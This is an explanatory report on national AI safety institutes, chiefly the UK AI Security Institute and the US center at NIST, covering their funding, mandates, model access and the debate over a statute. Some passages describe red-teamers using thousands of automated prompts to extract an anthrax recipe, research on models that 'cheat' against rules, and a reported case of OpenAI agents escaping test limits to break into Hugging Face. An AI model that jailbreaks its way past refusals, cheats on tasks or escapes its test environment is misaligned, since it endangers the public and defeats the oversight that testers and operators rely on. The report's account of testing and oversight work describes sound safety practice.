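# National AI safety institutes: how they are set up, what keeps them going, and what depends on them in rules for open model weights

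## What a national AI safety institute is and what its survival depends on

A national AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and about a dozen governments now have a similar body. The official names vary and keep changing. The British body (the UK institute from here on) became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one (the US center) now has its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Department of Commerce.

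Most national AI safety institutes do not regulate. Most were also created by a minister's decision rather than by law, so a later minister can reverse that decision without asking a legislature.

### What the staff do

*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article, described four testers in London who were trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused plain requests. The testers then ran a custom algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and equipment with a step-by-step recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The testers pass such findings to the developer, who tries to fix the weakness and reports back. This is red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weak points before somebody hostile does.

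Red teaming is one form of evaluation, a systematic test of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK institute's founding paper, set out four areas for early tests: help with crime and weapons, effects on society such as bias and manipulation, the strength of safeguards, and abilities that could let a system escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.

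The institutes' other work builds on the testing. Staff look for better ways to test models, partly because a poor test can make a model look weaker than it is. They also write guidance for developers and tell ministers what developments to expect. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups this work into research, standards and cooperation, with evaluations playing a part in each. The mix differs a good deal by country. Japan's institute, for example, announced early on that it would do no research and development of its own.

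### Tests before release, and open weights

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of a model before its developer releases it. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but kept it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The UK institute got access anyway, and its findings came out six days after the announcement.

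Institutes usually get this access through voluntary agreements, contracts that let them test a developer's models and that the developer can leave. In May 2026 the US center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, the center had by then run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers also provide versions with weaker guardrails so that testers can measure what a model can do when it does not refuse.

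Early testing matters most for open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download, run and modify. The Chinese company Z.ai released one such model, GLM-5.2, on June 16, 2026. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and the developer can switch it off or shut customers out. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to do roughly that, by cutting off foreign access to its two most advanced models, as Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* recounts. Such an order could not work on GLM-5.2, because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. Anyone with a copy can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

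Whether a particular release is dangerous depends on its marginal risk, which is the risk that releasing the weights adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already make possible. Suppose an open-weight model can find a flaw in a bank's software. Releasing it adds little risk if a criminal could get the same help from an ordinary scanning tool or an easily tricked closed model, but a lot if scanning tools miss the flaw and closed models reliably refuse to help.

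Estimating this requires testing open and closed models side by side. The AI Security Institute did this on cyber tasks and found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The lag is useful for a minister to know, but it covers only half of the question because it doesn't measure how well the closed models' safeguards were holding in the meantime.

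### Regulators, standards bodies and private evaluators

Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* compares the institute's work to car safety. The US road safety regulator crashes cars with dummies in them into walls, publishes the data, and then sets national standards. An AI safety institute does only the testing. The UK government stated in its institute's founding paper that the evaluations would not be a pass/fail test, that the institute would not declare any system safe, and that it would not be responsible for release decisions. The European Union's AI Office is the main exception. Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* points out that the office, unlike the national institutes, enforces a law, the EU AI Act.

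Writers disagree about whether the institutes' lack of power is a strength. Araujo and colleagues thought in 2024 that it had served the early institutes well, because it kept them small and out of political fights. They also thought that being part of government helped the institutes get models, since companies that refused could expect tougher rules later. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a 2026 article on the US center, complains instead that nobody in the federal government or at the leading developers is legally obliged to listen to the center's experts. Both views seem partly right. But the 2024 argument works only as long as companies believe they will face a law if they don't cooperate, and the strength of that belief will vary with the government of the day.

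Standards bodies also differ from safety institutes. They publish agreed documents on how to do something, typically after long committee work among companies and governments. Institutes supply some of what goes into these documents, such as test methods and baselines for comparison, and *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposes three models for how the two might cooperate. The distinction is less clear in the United States, because the US center belongs to a standards agency and helps industry write voluntary standards. Critics of the early institutes complained about this overlap.

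Private evaluators, such as Apollo Research, run many of the same tests as the national institutes, and some of them started earlier. The field grew quickly inside companies and a few nonprofits in late 2022 and early 2023. But private groups lack secret knowledge. To judge whether a chatbot's answer about a nerve agent is dangerous, an evaluator has to know which details a weapon maker would be missing, and states keep those details classified. The UK government gave this reason in 2023 when it argued that only governments can run evaluations on national security. It added that outsiders could not verify the tests developers ran on their own models.

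### From a taskforce to a network

The first national AI safety institute was British. In April 2023 the UK government announced a taskforce on advanced models, with an initial £100 million. On November 2, at the end of the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, it put the taskforce on a permanent footing, according to the government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. The declaration that governments signed at Bletchley singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern, and institutes still focus their testing on them.

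The institutes formed an international network in 2024 to align their research, testing and guidance. Its members dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, and it is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. India and China are not members, but The New York Times counts both as having similar institutes, so the number of institutes varies by source.

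### Seven design choices

Governments copied the idea quickly but set up their institutes very differently. Most of the differences that affect survival come from seven choices: the legal basis, the host organization, the source and length of the funding, the power to hire at competitive pay, access to models, freedom to publish, and the mandate.

A body has a statutory footing when an act of the legislature establishes it and sets its duties. Without one, it lasts only as long as the minister or president above it wants it to. The US center has no statutory footing; Transformer notes that no law codifies its long list of responsibilities.

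Every institute is also part of a larger organization. The UK institute is a directorate of the science ministry, the US center belongs to NIST, and Japan's institute is in an agency under the economy ministry. The host matters because it determines, in practice, who takes the findings to senior officials. If the host is weak or reluctant, the results of good tests may never reach them. In June 2026, the Commerce Department, the US center's parent department, blocked Anthropic's models. The center had apparently tested one of them days before, but according to Transformer, its evaluations had little influence on what the department did. Some members of Congress have discussed placing the center elsewhere, on the grounds that a department devoted to economic growth may not always want to hear about safety.

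US law funds a program in two steps. An authorization permits the program and specifies an amount, and an appropriation supplies the money. A pending House bill, H.R. 9363, would authorize $20 million a year for the US center. The center received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Even if the bill passed, the center would get no additional money until Congress appropriated it.

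The UK government promised its institute a steady annual amount to the end of the decade, on condition that the institute could show it still needed the money. The Associated Press puts the US center's budget at about one-eighth of the UK institute's, while Transformer puts it at slightly more than one-sixth. The gap between these estimates is smaller than it looks because Transformer counts half of a two-year, $10 million federal loan to the US center. Both ratios imply a UK budget of $80 million to $90 million a year. An institute with short-term or uncertain funding cannot credibly offer researchers jobs or reserve computing power beyond the next budget.

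Institutes compete with companies for researchers who can test models. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July 2026 that these people could easily earn more at a company, and that he hoped to attract them for "tours of duty". Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the UK institute with attracting top technical people despite paying less than the private sector. An institute that cannot hire such people can read developers' test reports but has no one who could repeat the tests.

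Access to models is the choice that governments control least. The UK institute has no legal power to make developers share anything. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and the institute regained access after 17 days. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said afterwards that "when you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Testers without early access get a model on the same day as everyone else, including attackers.

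An institute that is not allowed to publish its test results can still warn its own government, but customers, foreign governments and independent researchers must rely on the developer's own claims.

Finally, the mandate sets out what the staff are supposed to look for. The UK founding paper covered risks ranging from weapons to biased outputs. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page names a narrower set of risks (cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons), but it also tells the center to assess international competition in AI and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. A vague or crowded mandate is probably worse for an institute's survival than the overspecialization critics saw in the early institutes, because it lets each new minister assign the same staff different work.

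Being strong on one of these choices does not make an institute strong on another. In September 2026 the UK institute had money, staff and a good reputation, and it still lost access to models. A statute would have protected the institute's existence, but it would have secured access only if it also required developers to hand over their models. Even that might not have been enough, because most of the developers are in another country.

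### How an institute ends or fades

The most direct way to end an institute is to abolish it, which takes only another ministerial decision if the institute was set up by one. Loss of funding can also end it, without an announcement. That loss can be gradual, as when a budget stays at $10 million for three years while the models to be tested grow in number and ability.

A government can also give the body a new mandate and a new name. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, saying that censorship and regulation had been passed off as national security. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* said the center's main role looked "more or less the same". The center was renamed again after an executive order of September 29, 2026, under which NIST is replacing "artificial intelligence"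 with "super intelligence" in its communications. A new name is weak evidence that an institute is in decline, though the two can occur together.

The effects of a transfer are harder to judge. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the US center's senior officials into the White House. Some critics fear that politics or the industry's wishes will then influence the center's findings. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Either might prove true, and what happens to the staff who remain at NIST also matters.

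Losing people is a more familiar problem. The White House pushed out one director of the US center, Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

An institute can lose access to some models but not others. In a letter published in September 2026, the UK institute reported that, according to Anthropic, no organization outside the United States had access to a model called Mythos 5.1. The institute remained open and fully staffed, but it could not test this important model.

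The last way is an order not to publish. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported in June 2026 that administration officials had told the US center to halt publication of its model assessments, while its internal testing went on. (NIST's website does list an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the middle of that same month, so the halt may not have been complete.)

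Everything on this list except abolition can happen to an institute that still has its name, its website and its seat in the international network. The main reason is that a government has to announce a closure and defend it, at home and to foreign partners, but it can stop an institute's reports or borrow its senior staff with an instruction that the public may learn of only from leaks. So a government that has lost interest in an institute, or wants its work done elsewhere, has little reason to abolish it and some reason to keep it open in name.

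Durability therefore has to mean how far a body keeps its function (its staff, access to models, and publications) when governments and priorities change. Outsiders can at least partly check these. Transformer did so in 2026 by looking at the safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic issued with their new models. The documents listed multiple vulnerabilities that the UK institute had found and none from the US center, a difference that the center's name would not have revealed. This is a rough measure, since a center under orders to keep its assessments private may have found things that no public document would mention.

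## The United Kingdom: a well-funded institute without a law of its own

Since April 2023 the British testing body has had four names and two host departments, and has served under three prime ministers. Parliament has never passed an act that establishes it or sets its duties. It has still kept its funding and most of its mandate, which makes the British case good for examining how much an institute's survival depends on a law.

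### From a taskforce to an institute

The taskforce that preceded the institute had a wider job than testing. According to a ministerial statement of September 2023, the government announced an initial £100 million for an expert group that would help the country adopt new AI systems (Parallel Parliament, 2023). The taskforce was originally called the AI Foundation Model Taskforce (Markson, *New AI Safety Institute seeks to ‘prevent surprise from unexpected advances’*). Ian Hogarth became its chair in June 2023. In September it took the name Frontier AI Taskforce and published its first progress report. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the institute on October 26, according to a letter the technology secretary sent to a House of Lords committee a week later (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*).

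The conversion split the taskforce. Its research team became the core of the institute, and Hogarth and the external advisory board moved with it. The taskforce's other work, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening the country's own AI capabilities, stayed with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (the science ministry) as ordinary policy work. So the people who tested models did not also have to promote them. The US center, which writes standards with industry and looks after American competitiveness, has never separated these roles as clearly.

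The founding paper gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its scope covered open-source as well as closed systems and explicitly included both safety and security, a detail that became relevant 15 months later.

### The change from "safety" to "security"

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that took office in July 2024, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. The official release, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, states that the institute would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. The team's early subjects included the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the defence ministry's science laboratory and more closely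 with the National Cyber Security Centre. The release mentions in half a sentence that the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech.

When the government renamed the institute, Kyle said that its work "won't change", and Hogarth said that it had focused on security from the start, according to Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic*.

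Critics disagreed, for different reasons. Jackson (2025), in *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, called the announcement a significant departure from the government's promise at the 2023 launch to explore every risk, from bias and misinformation to a loss of control over AI. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* connected it with the government's refusal that same week to sign a declaration on open and ethical AI at a summit in Paris. The AI Now Institute, in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), was mainly worried about defence. It argued that the partnership with the military laboratory meant the government was turning toward the use of advanced AI in national security just as the big developers were entering that market, and that such systems have their own security weaknesses.

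The founding paper gives some support to both sides. Hogarth is right that the paper put weapons and cybercrime first among the institute's testing priorities. But bias was also a priority, and the paper suggested that the institute might build tools to find it in training data, so the government did drop something it had promised. Kyle's claim that the work wouldn't change can be wholly true only if the institute had done little work on bias.

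The UK institute has kept studying loss of control, so the critics' larger fear, that "security" would displace work on more speculative risks, has not come true so far. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes the institute's research on models that "cheat", meaning they pursue a task outside its scope or against explicit rules. The research suggests that cheating could become harder to detect and more damaging as models improve.

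How the government made the change may matter more for durability than what it changed. Kyle informed Parliament through a written statement on February 24, ten days after his speech in Munich (UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). He did not need a vote because there was no act to amend, so a later minister could take loss of control off the list just as easily.

### Staff, computers and models

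Until July 2026 the UK institute was a directorate of the science ministry, with no separate legal existence. Its leaders have had close ties to the center of government and to the intelligence services. The encyclopedia entry *AI Security Institute* names Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, as interim director in early 2026, and Jade Leung, the prime minister's AI adviser, as chief technology officer. By September 2026 the director was Henry de Zoete. These ties help with testing that requires classified knowledge, and probably also help the institute's findings reach people who can act on them.

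The UK government expected from the start that companies and civil society groups would lend staff to the institute, which is one way around its lower pay. Secondment brings in current knowledge of how developers work, but it creates a conflict of interest if a tester expects to return to a company whose models the institute examines.

The founding paper promised the institute priority access to the AI Research Resource, a public pool of computers that includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. This access is most useful for research and for open-weight models, since computing power alone doesn't give the institute a copy of a closed model.

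The institute relies on companies' goodwill for access to closed models. In 2023 the leading companies pledged to give the taskforce priority access to their models, and the founding paper said only that the government would seek the same for the institute. This worked well for a long time. On June 16, 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of a handful of organizations with access to both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before their release (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

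Some of the coverage makes what went wrong three months later sound more certain than it is. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* states as fact that the Trump administration blocked testers outside the United States. But according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, the report of a White House request came from Politico, which relied on two anonymous sources, one of them a senior American official. The Indian Express notes that British ministers never confirmed any loss of access beyond Mythos 5.1.

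Still, the government's own account suggests that something significant had happened. On October 12, Narayan, the AI minister, said that Britain had spent weeks working with the US government and the developers to "retain access" before release. The talks had run from a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted in Scotland to the United Nations General Assembly in New York. He then confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The arrangement is fragile because it takes this much diplomacy to maintain, however good the testers are.

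### The move to the Cabinet Office

Andy Burnham became prime minister on July 20, 2026, and immediately broke up the science ministry. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, most of the ministry's work went to the business and culture departments. The UK institute, AI strategy and responsibility for the use of AI in the public sector went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. Narayan became the first AI minister to attend cabinet, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*.

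Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganize them at random, and Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, called the break-up "a big mistake", as Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reported. The Institute for Government, a think tank, had considered the science ministry one of the rare new departments with a clear logic. Its researchers estimated that any new department costs at least £15 million upfront and far more in lost productivity.

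The institute itself gained closeness to the prime minister. The first visible result came around the beginning of December 2026, when Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and cited conversations with the institute among his reasons. He also asked the institute to publish the letter in which it had briefed him, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Few testing bodies get their findings to the head of government so directly. This closeness also carries a risk, because a prime minister can ask the institute to withhold a letter too.

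### The money

Official documents contain three main funding commitments. The first was £100 million for the taskforce in April 2023. The second was the founding paper's conditional promise of steady funding to the end of the decade, pegged to the taskforce's 2024–25 funding. The third was an additional £120 million, which the Chancellor, John Healey, announced in October 2026 (HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026)). He confirmed it in his Budget, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

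None of these commitments includes an annual figure. The founding paper did not quantify the annual amount, and HM Treasury gave no period for the £120 million, although it specified three years for a smaller item in the same package, £23 million for a new institute on the economics of AI. At the exchange rate in Raconteur's article, £120 million is about $160 million, nearly twice the annual budget of $80 million to $90 million that American press comparisons imply. The money would raise the institute's budget by roughly 60 percent if spread over three years, and by less if it has to last to the end of the decade.

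The institute's legal form makes its funding harder to track. As a directorate, it is funded through its department's budget, whereas a separate public body would normally publish its own accounts. Outsiders therefore learn about the institute's finances mostly when ministers announce new funding.

The Budget also funded two new bodies whose subjects are close to the institute's existing work. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the technology industry's trade association, counts more than £415 million for AI security, of which the institute gets a little under 30 percent. A new AI Biosecurity Lab gets £100 million. A National Agentic Security Unit gets £40 million to investigate incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) go beyond what their operators intended. The spending figures don't show whether the institute will become the scientific center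 of a larger system or lose staff and subjects to the newer bodies.

The biosecurity lab will also receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is separate from the institute, but the government is accepting large gifts in kind from two companies whose models the institute tests. Earlier, on the day the institute was renamed, Kyle also announced a partnership with Anthropic on economic growth, which the institute did not run either. A government with more to lose from a quarrel with a developer may still be less willing to publish awkward results about that developer.

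### The bill that has not come

Labour's election manifesto had promised action on the most advanced models. Shortly after taking office, Kyle told executives of the big technology companies that an AI bill was coming. Jackson reports that the bill would focus on systems like ChatGPT and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, a public organization that ministers fund but don't run day to day.

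The bill was delayed, and in January 2025 the government published an action plan that focused on growth and innovation. A witness later told a UK parliamentary committee that the consultation on the bill was reportedly late again. The government had said the bill would cover "tomorrow's models, not today's", and the witness expected it to be too narrow to deal with systems already in use.

Ministers' answer had changed by May 2026, when an MP asked how the government was making sure that companies developed AI responsibly. Narayan named the institute's expertise, a private industry of AI auditors, and "robust regulation at the point of use" (Westminster Brief's *Artificial intelligence*). Under this policy, existing regulators have the power to police what people do with AI in their own sectors, and the institute's role is to supply knowledge.

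Incidents in summer 2026 put the policy under pressure. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. On September 4, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether the developers' voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)).

Three days later, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told MPs that in the institute's tests, the length of the cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. He acknowledged that the institute itself had reported one of the summer's incidents. However, the update lists no bill on frontier AI that could be used to fulfil the promise of 2024. The minister used the institute's evidence to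 show that the problem was urgent but left the institute's legal position unchanged. On the same day, speakers at an event in Parliament called for a statutory footing for the institute and licenses for advanced AI, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*.

A week later, on September 14, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of MPs and peers, asked for much more in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*: a law that covers the whole AI supply chain, with heavier duties for riskier systems, and a single regulator to enforce it. The committee pointed out that developers deal with the institute voluntarily, that the institute has no statutory power, and that no regulator can test a system before release or stop a release it considers unacceptable. The new regulator would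 be independent, write codes of practice, and impose sanctions, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

The committee wanted a body with power over the companies that make models, whereas the request at the September 7 event was for a statute to protect the institute, which studies models. The committee could get what it wanted without any change to the institute's status.

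The government's language has since changed more than its plans. In a letter of September 23, Narayan (2026) told another committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October he said that the government would "legislate wherever necessary" and was considering changes to a cybersecurity bill already before the Lords, including ways to report serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization, replied that there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). She added that even the reporting duty might apply only to the victims of an incident, such as operators of essential services.

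Burnham's statement around the beginning of December also kept the arrangement with companies voluntary. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and named independent checks on developers as one of four principles for an international agreement. But he asked the companies for transparency and offered them the institute's help with evaluation.

### Why it has lasted

One explanation for the institute's survival is that it became too useful to close, because it started with far more funding than its foreign counterparts and hired people who could find weaknesses that developers had missed. The other explanation is political. Conservative ministers created it, two Labour governments found it convenient to keep, and the turn to security gave it a purpose that almost nobody in British politics opposes.

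The political explanation fits the sequence of events better, because having a budget does not explain why that budget was renewed. The 2023 promise was conditional, and any later government could have declared the condition unmet. Kyle instead gave the institute a role that suited a government preoccupied with growth. He told Parliament that the growth plan depended on dealing with the risks of AI, which made the testers part of the plan rather than an obstacle to it. Industry agreed, and techUK had asked for more money for the institute before the 2026 Budget.

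The science ministry was created in the same year as the institute, had much more money, and employed plenty of capable people, but Burnham abolished it in a day and moved the institute closer to himself. The comparison is imperfect, because new prime ministers often rearrange departments and most of the ministry's work continued elsewhere. The US center also suggests that survival depends on more than money, since it has lasted for nearly three years on a small fraction of the British budget.

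But money and talent, rather than politics, explain why the institute is worth protecting. Developers fix the flaws its testers report and credit them in public, and ministers can quote its measurements to Parliament. Without good staff, the institute might well have survived only in name. Political support most likely kept it open while its staff kept it useful, and each made the other easier to sustain.

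Neither explanation has faced a hard test, because no British government so far has wanted to get rid of the institute or been seriously embarrassed by it. Three prime ministers have seen a use for it, but that is weak evidence of what would happen under one who didn't.

### For and against a statute

Debate about a statute often conflates two laws that Parliament could pass separately. One would establish the institute, set its duties and perhaps protect its right to publish. The other would require developers to hand over their models for testing.

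The main arguments for the first kind of law are protection and accountability. A minister could no longer close the institute or rewrite its mandate alone, and the institute would have duties toward Parliament, which are limited at present. In July 2026 the Commons business committee asked to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. It waited almost two months for a confirmation, and the date it was given fell in a recess. The committee's chair complained that public institutions should not treat Parliament like this (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The cause may have been only a scheduling problem, but a directorate answers to its minister first, and a committee can do little beyond writing letters if it is unhappy with the response.

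A statute would protect less than its supporters sometimes suggest. The Equality and Human Rights Commission has duties in law, but its budget has stood at £17.1 million since 2012. Its chair told MPs and peers in February 2026 that this amounted to a 35 percent cut, as Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reports. She and other regulators said they lacked resources, not legal powers. The UK institute's funding, by contrast, has grown without a statute. A guaranteed budget would probably do more than a statute for the institute's testing over the next few years.

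A mandate fixed in law would be harder to update as the subject changes. Drafters in 2023 would have found it difficult to describe the summer's incidents with autonomous agents in a bill. As an arm's-length body, the institute might also lose some of its newly acquired closeness to the prime minister. These are reasons to write its duties broadly, but they hardly justify leaving it with no statutory duties.

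The second kind of law raises the fear that the institute would lose developers' cooperation if it gained legal powers. The argument is that companies now give the testers more than any law would be likely to specify, including models with weakened safeguards and frank daily conversation about problems, partly because the institute can't punish them. Once a finding could lead to a fine or a blocked release, company lawyers would review every exchange, and the testers would get only what the statute required. The founding paper helped avoid this problem by promising that the institute would not be a regulator. The US government might also object, because the US center's tasks include protecting American companies from burdensome foreign rules.

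The fear is reasonable, but events in autumn 2026 weakened the case for it. If Politico's sources were right, the institute lost access because another government intervened, and years of goodwill between testers and developers did not prevent it. Voluntary access is worth less than it seemed if a third party can end it. A British law might not have preserved access either. Parliament could at most make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, and a developer caught between the two governments might release the model there later or not at all.

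Parliament could also separate the roles, so that a regulator holds the powers and the institute remains a technical adviser. According to evidence to the UK Parliament, ministers already describe the institute as a complement to existing regulators that gives them a deeper understanding of models before release. The difficulty is deciding how much the institute may tell the regulator. If it shares everything its testers learn, developers will treat the two bodies as one and become just as guarded. But a regulator that is told nothing will have to build its own team of testers and compete with the institute for the same few people.

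## The United States, 2023 to 2025: an institute that outlived the order behind it

Unlike the British institute, the American one has had to work for a government that opposed the policy behind it. Donald Trump had pledged to repeal the executive order that led to the US AI Safety Institute, and he revoked it in January 2025, soon after taking office. The institute stayed open, but within five months it had lost its director, dropped several subjects and taken a new name.

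### The order and the institute

President Joe Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, which Congress doesn't vote on and the next president can cancel with a signature. Two sections of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) dealt with testing advanced models.

Section 4.1 gave NIST 270 days to produce guidelines for developing AI systems safely, start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, and set out procedures for developers to red-team their own models. Section 4.2 required the Commerce Secretary to make any company developing a "dual-use foundation model" submit reports. This was the order's term for a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security or public health. The order's three examples of such threats were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or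 nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception.

The companies had to report their training plans, who held the models' weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of their red-team tests. Until the department set its own threshold, the duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The section did not require companies to hand over the models.

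Neither section mentions a safety institute. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the institute at the Bletchley summit on November 1, Rappler reported. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), it was meant to support the work the order had assigned to the department. It would help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and give researchers places to run tests.

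Biden's order assigned work, and the Commerce Department set up the institute to do it. Journalists often write that the order created the institute, but NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says only that the institute came after the order. The distinction explains most of what happened in 2025, because revoking the order cancelled the assignments, but closing the institute required a separate decision.

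### Why NIST, and what it could not offer

Raimondo said the institute would build on NIST's long history of developing standards. NIST began in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and had about 3,400 employees in 2024. Its scientists worked on information retrieval and speech recognition in the 1990s and later measured bias in facial recognition systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024). NIST had also written a voluntary guide to AI risks, the AI Risk Management Framework. At a November 2023 workshop, it told participants that their help had been essential to the guide's success (NIST, 2023).

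NIST cannot fine a company or ban a product. A developer can therefore show NIST's scientists an unreleased model without showing it to an enforcer, and politicians who dislike regulation can still support the work. In December 2024 the leaders of the Senate's AI caucus, a Republican and a Democrat, spoke well of NIST's role. Groups representing Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other companies were asking Congress to fund the institute and make it permanent.

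Dean Ball, then a researcher at the Mercatus Center, told Bloomberg Government that NIST had many fans in both parties. He had also written that many Republicans saw AI safety as a progressive cause or as another attempt at censorship by big technology companies. The Trump administration later kept the testers at NIST and removed the word "safety", which fits both observations.

A non-regulatory host also has limits, since it cannot make a company share a model. The order's reporting duty rested on the Commerce Secretary's authority under the Defense Production Act, a law about supplying the national defense, not on any power of NIST's. Much of the expertise on weapons and cyberattacks was in other parts of the government, so the institute had to rely on them for it.

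### What the institute built

NIST invited organizations to join a research consortium on November 2, 2023, the day after Raimondo's speech. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta joined, while Elon Musk's xAI and Tesla did not, according to Meyer (2025), *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*. Universities such as Stanford also joined. Members signed a research agreement with NIST that described the skills they should bring and the problems they would work on. NIST could propose the agreement's wording, which became important after the change of government.

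In February 2024 Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director and Elham Tabassi as its chief technology officer (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*). Kelly had helped write the executive order while working for Biden on economic policy (Whitford, 2025, *US AI Safety Institute head Kelly departs*). She therefore knew what the order's drafters wanted, but her appointment also tied the institute to one president.

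On August 29, 2024, the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company promised access to its major new models before and after release. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with the UK institute. Kelly called the agreements "just the start". They were memoranda of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described as not legally binding.

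The institute lacked specialist knowledge, so in November 2024 it set up and chaired the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members: the Defense Department, including its National Security Agency; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. The members agreed to share experts and equipment, develop new tests together, and run joint red-teaming exercises on subjects from nuclear security to conventional military uses.

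TRAINS implemented a national security memorandum that Biden had issued shortly before. The White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* shows that the memorandum fulfilled a requirement of the 2023 order. Like the institute, TRAINS therefore owed its existence indirectly to the order and outlived it.

### Testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the British

The American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on October 22, 2024, and OpenAI's o1 before its release on December 5.

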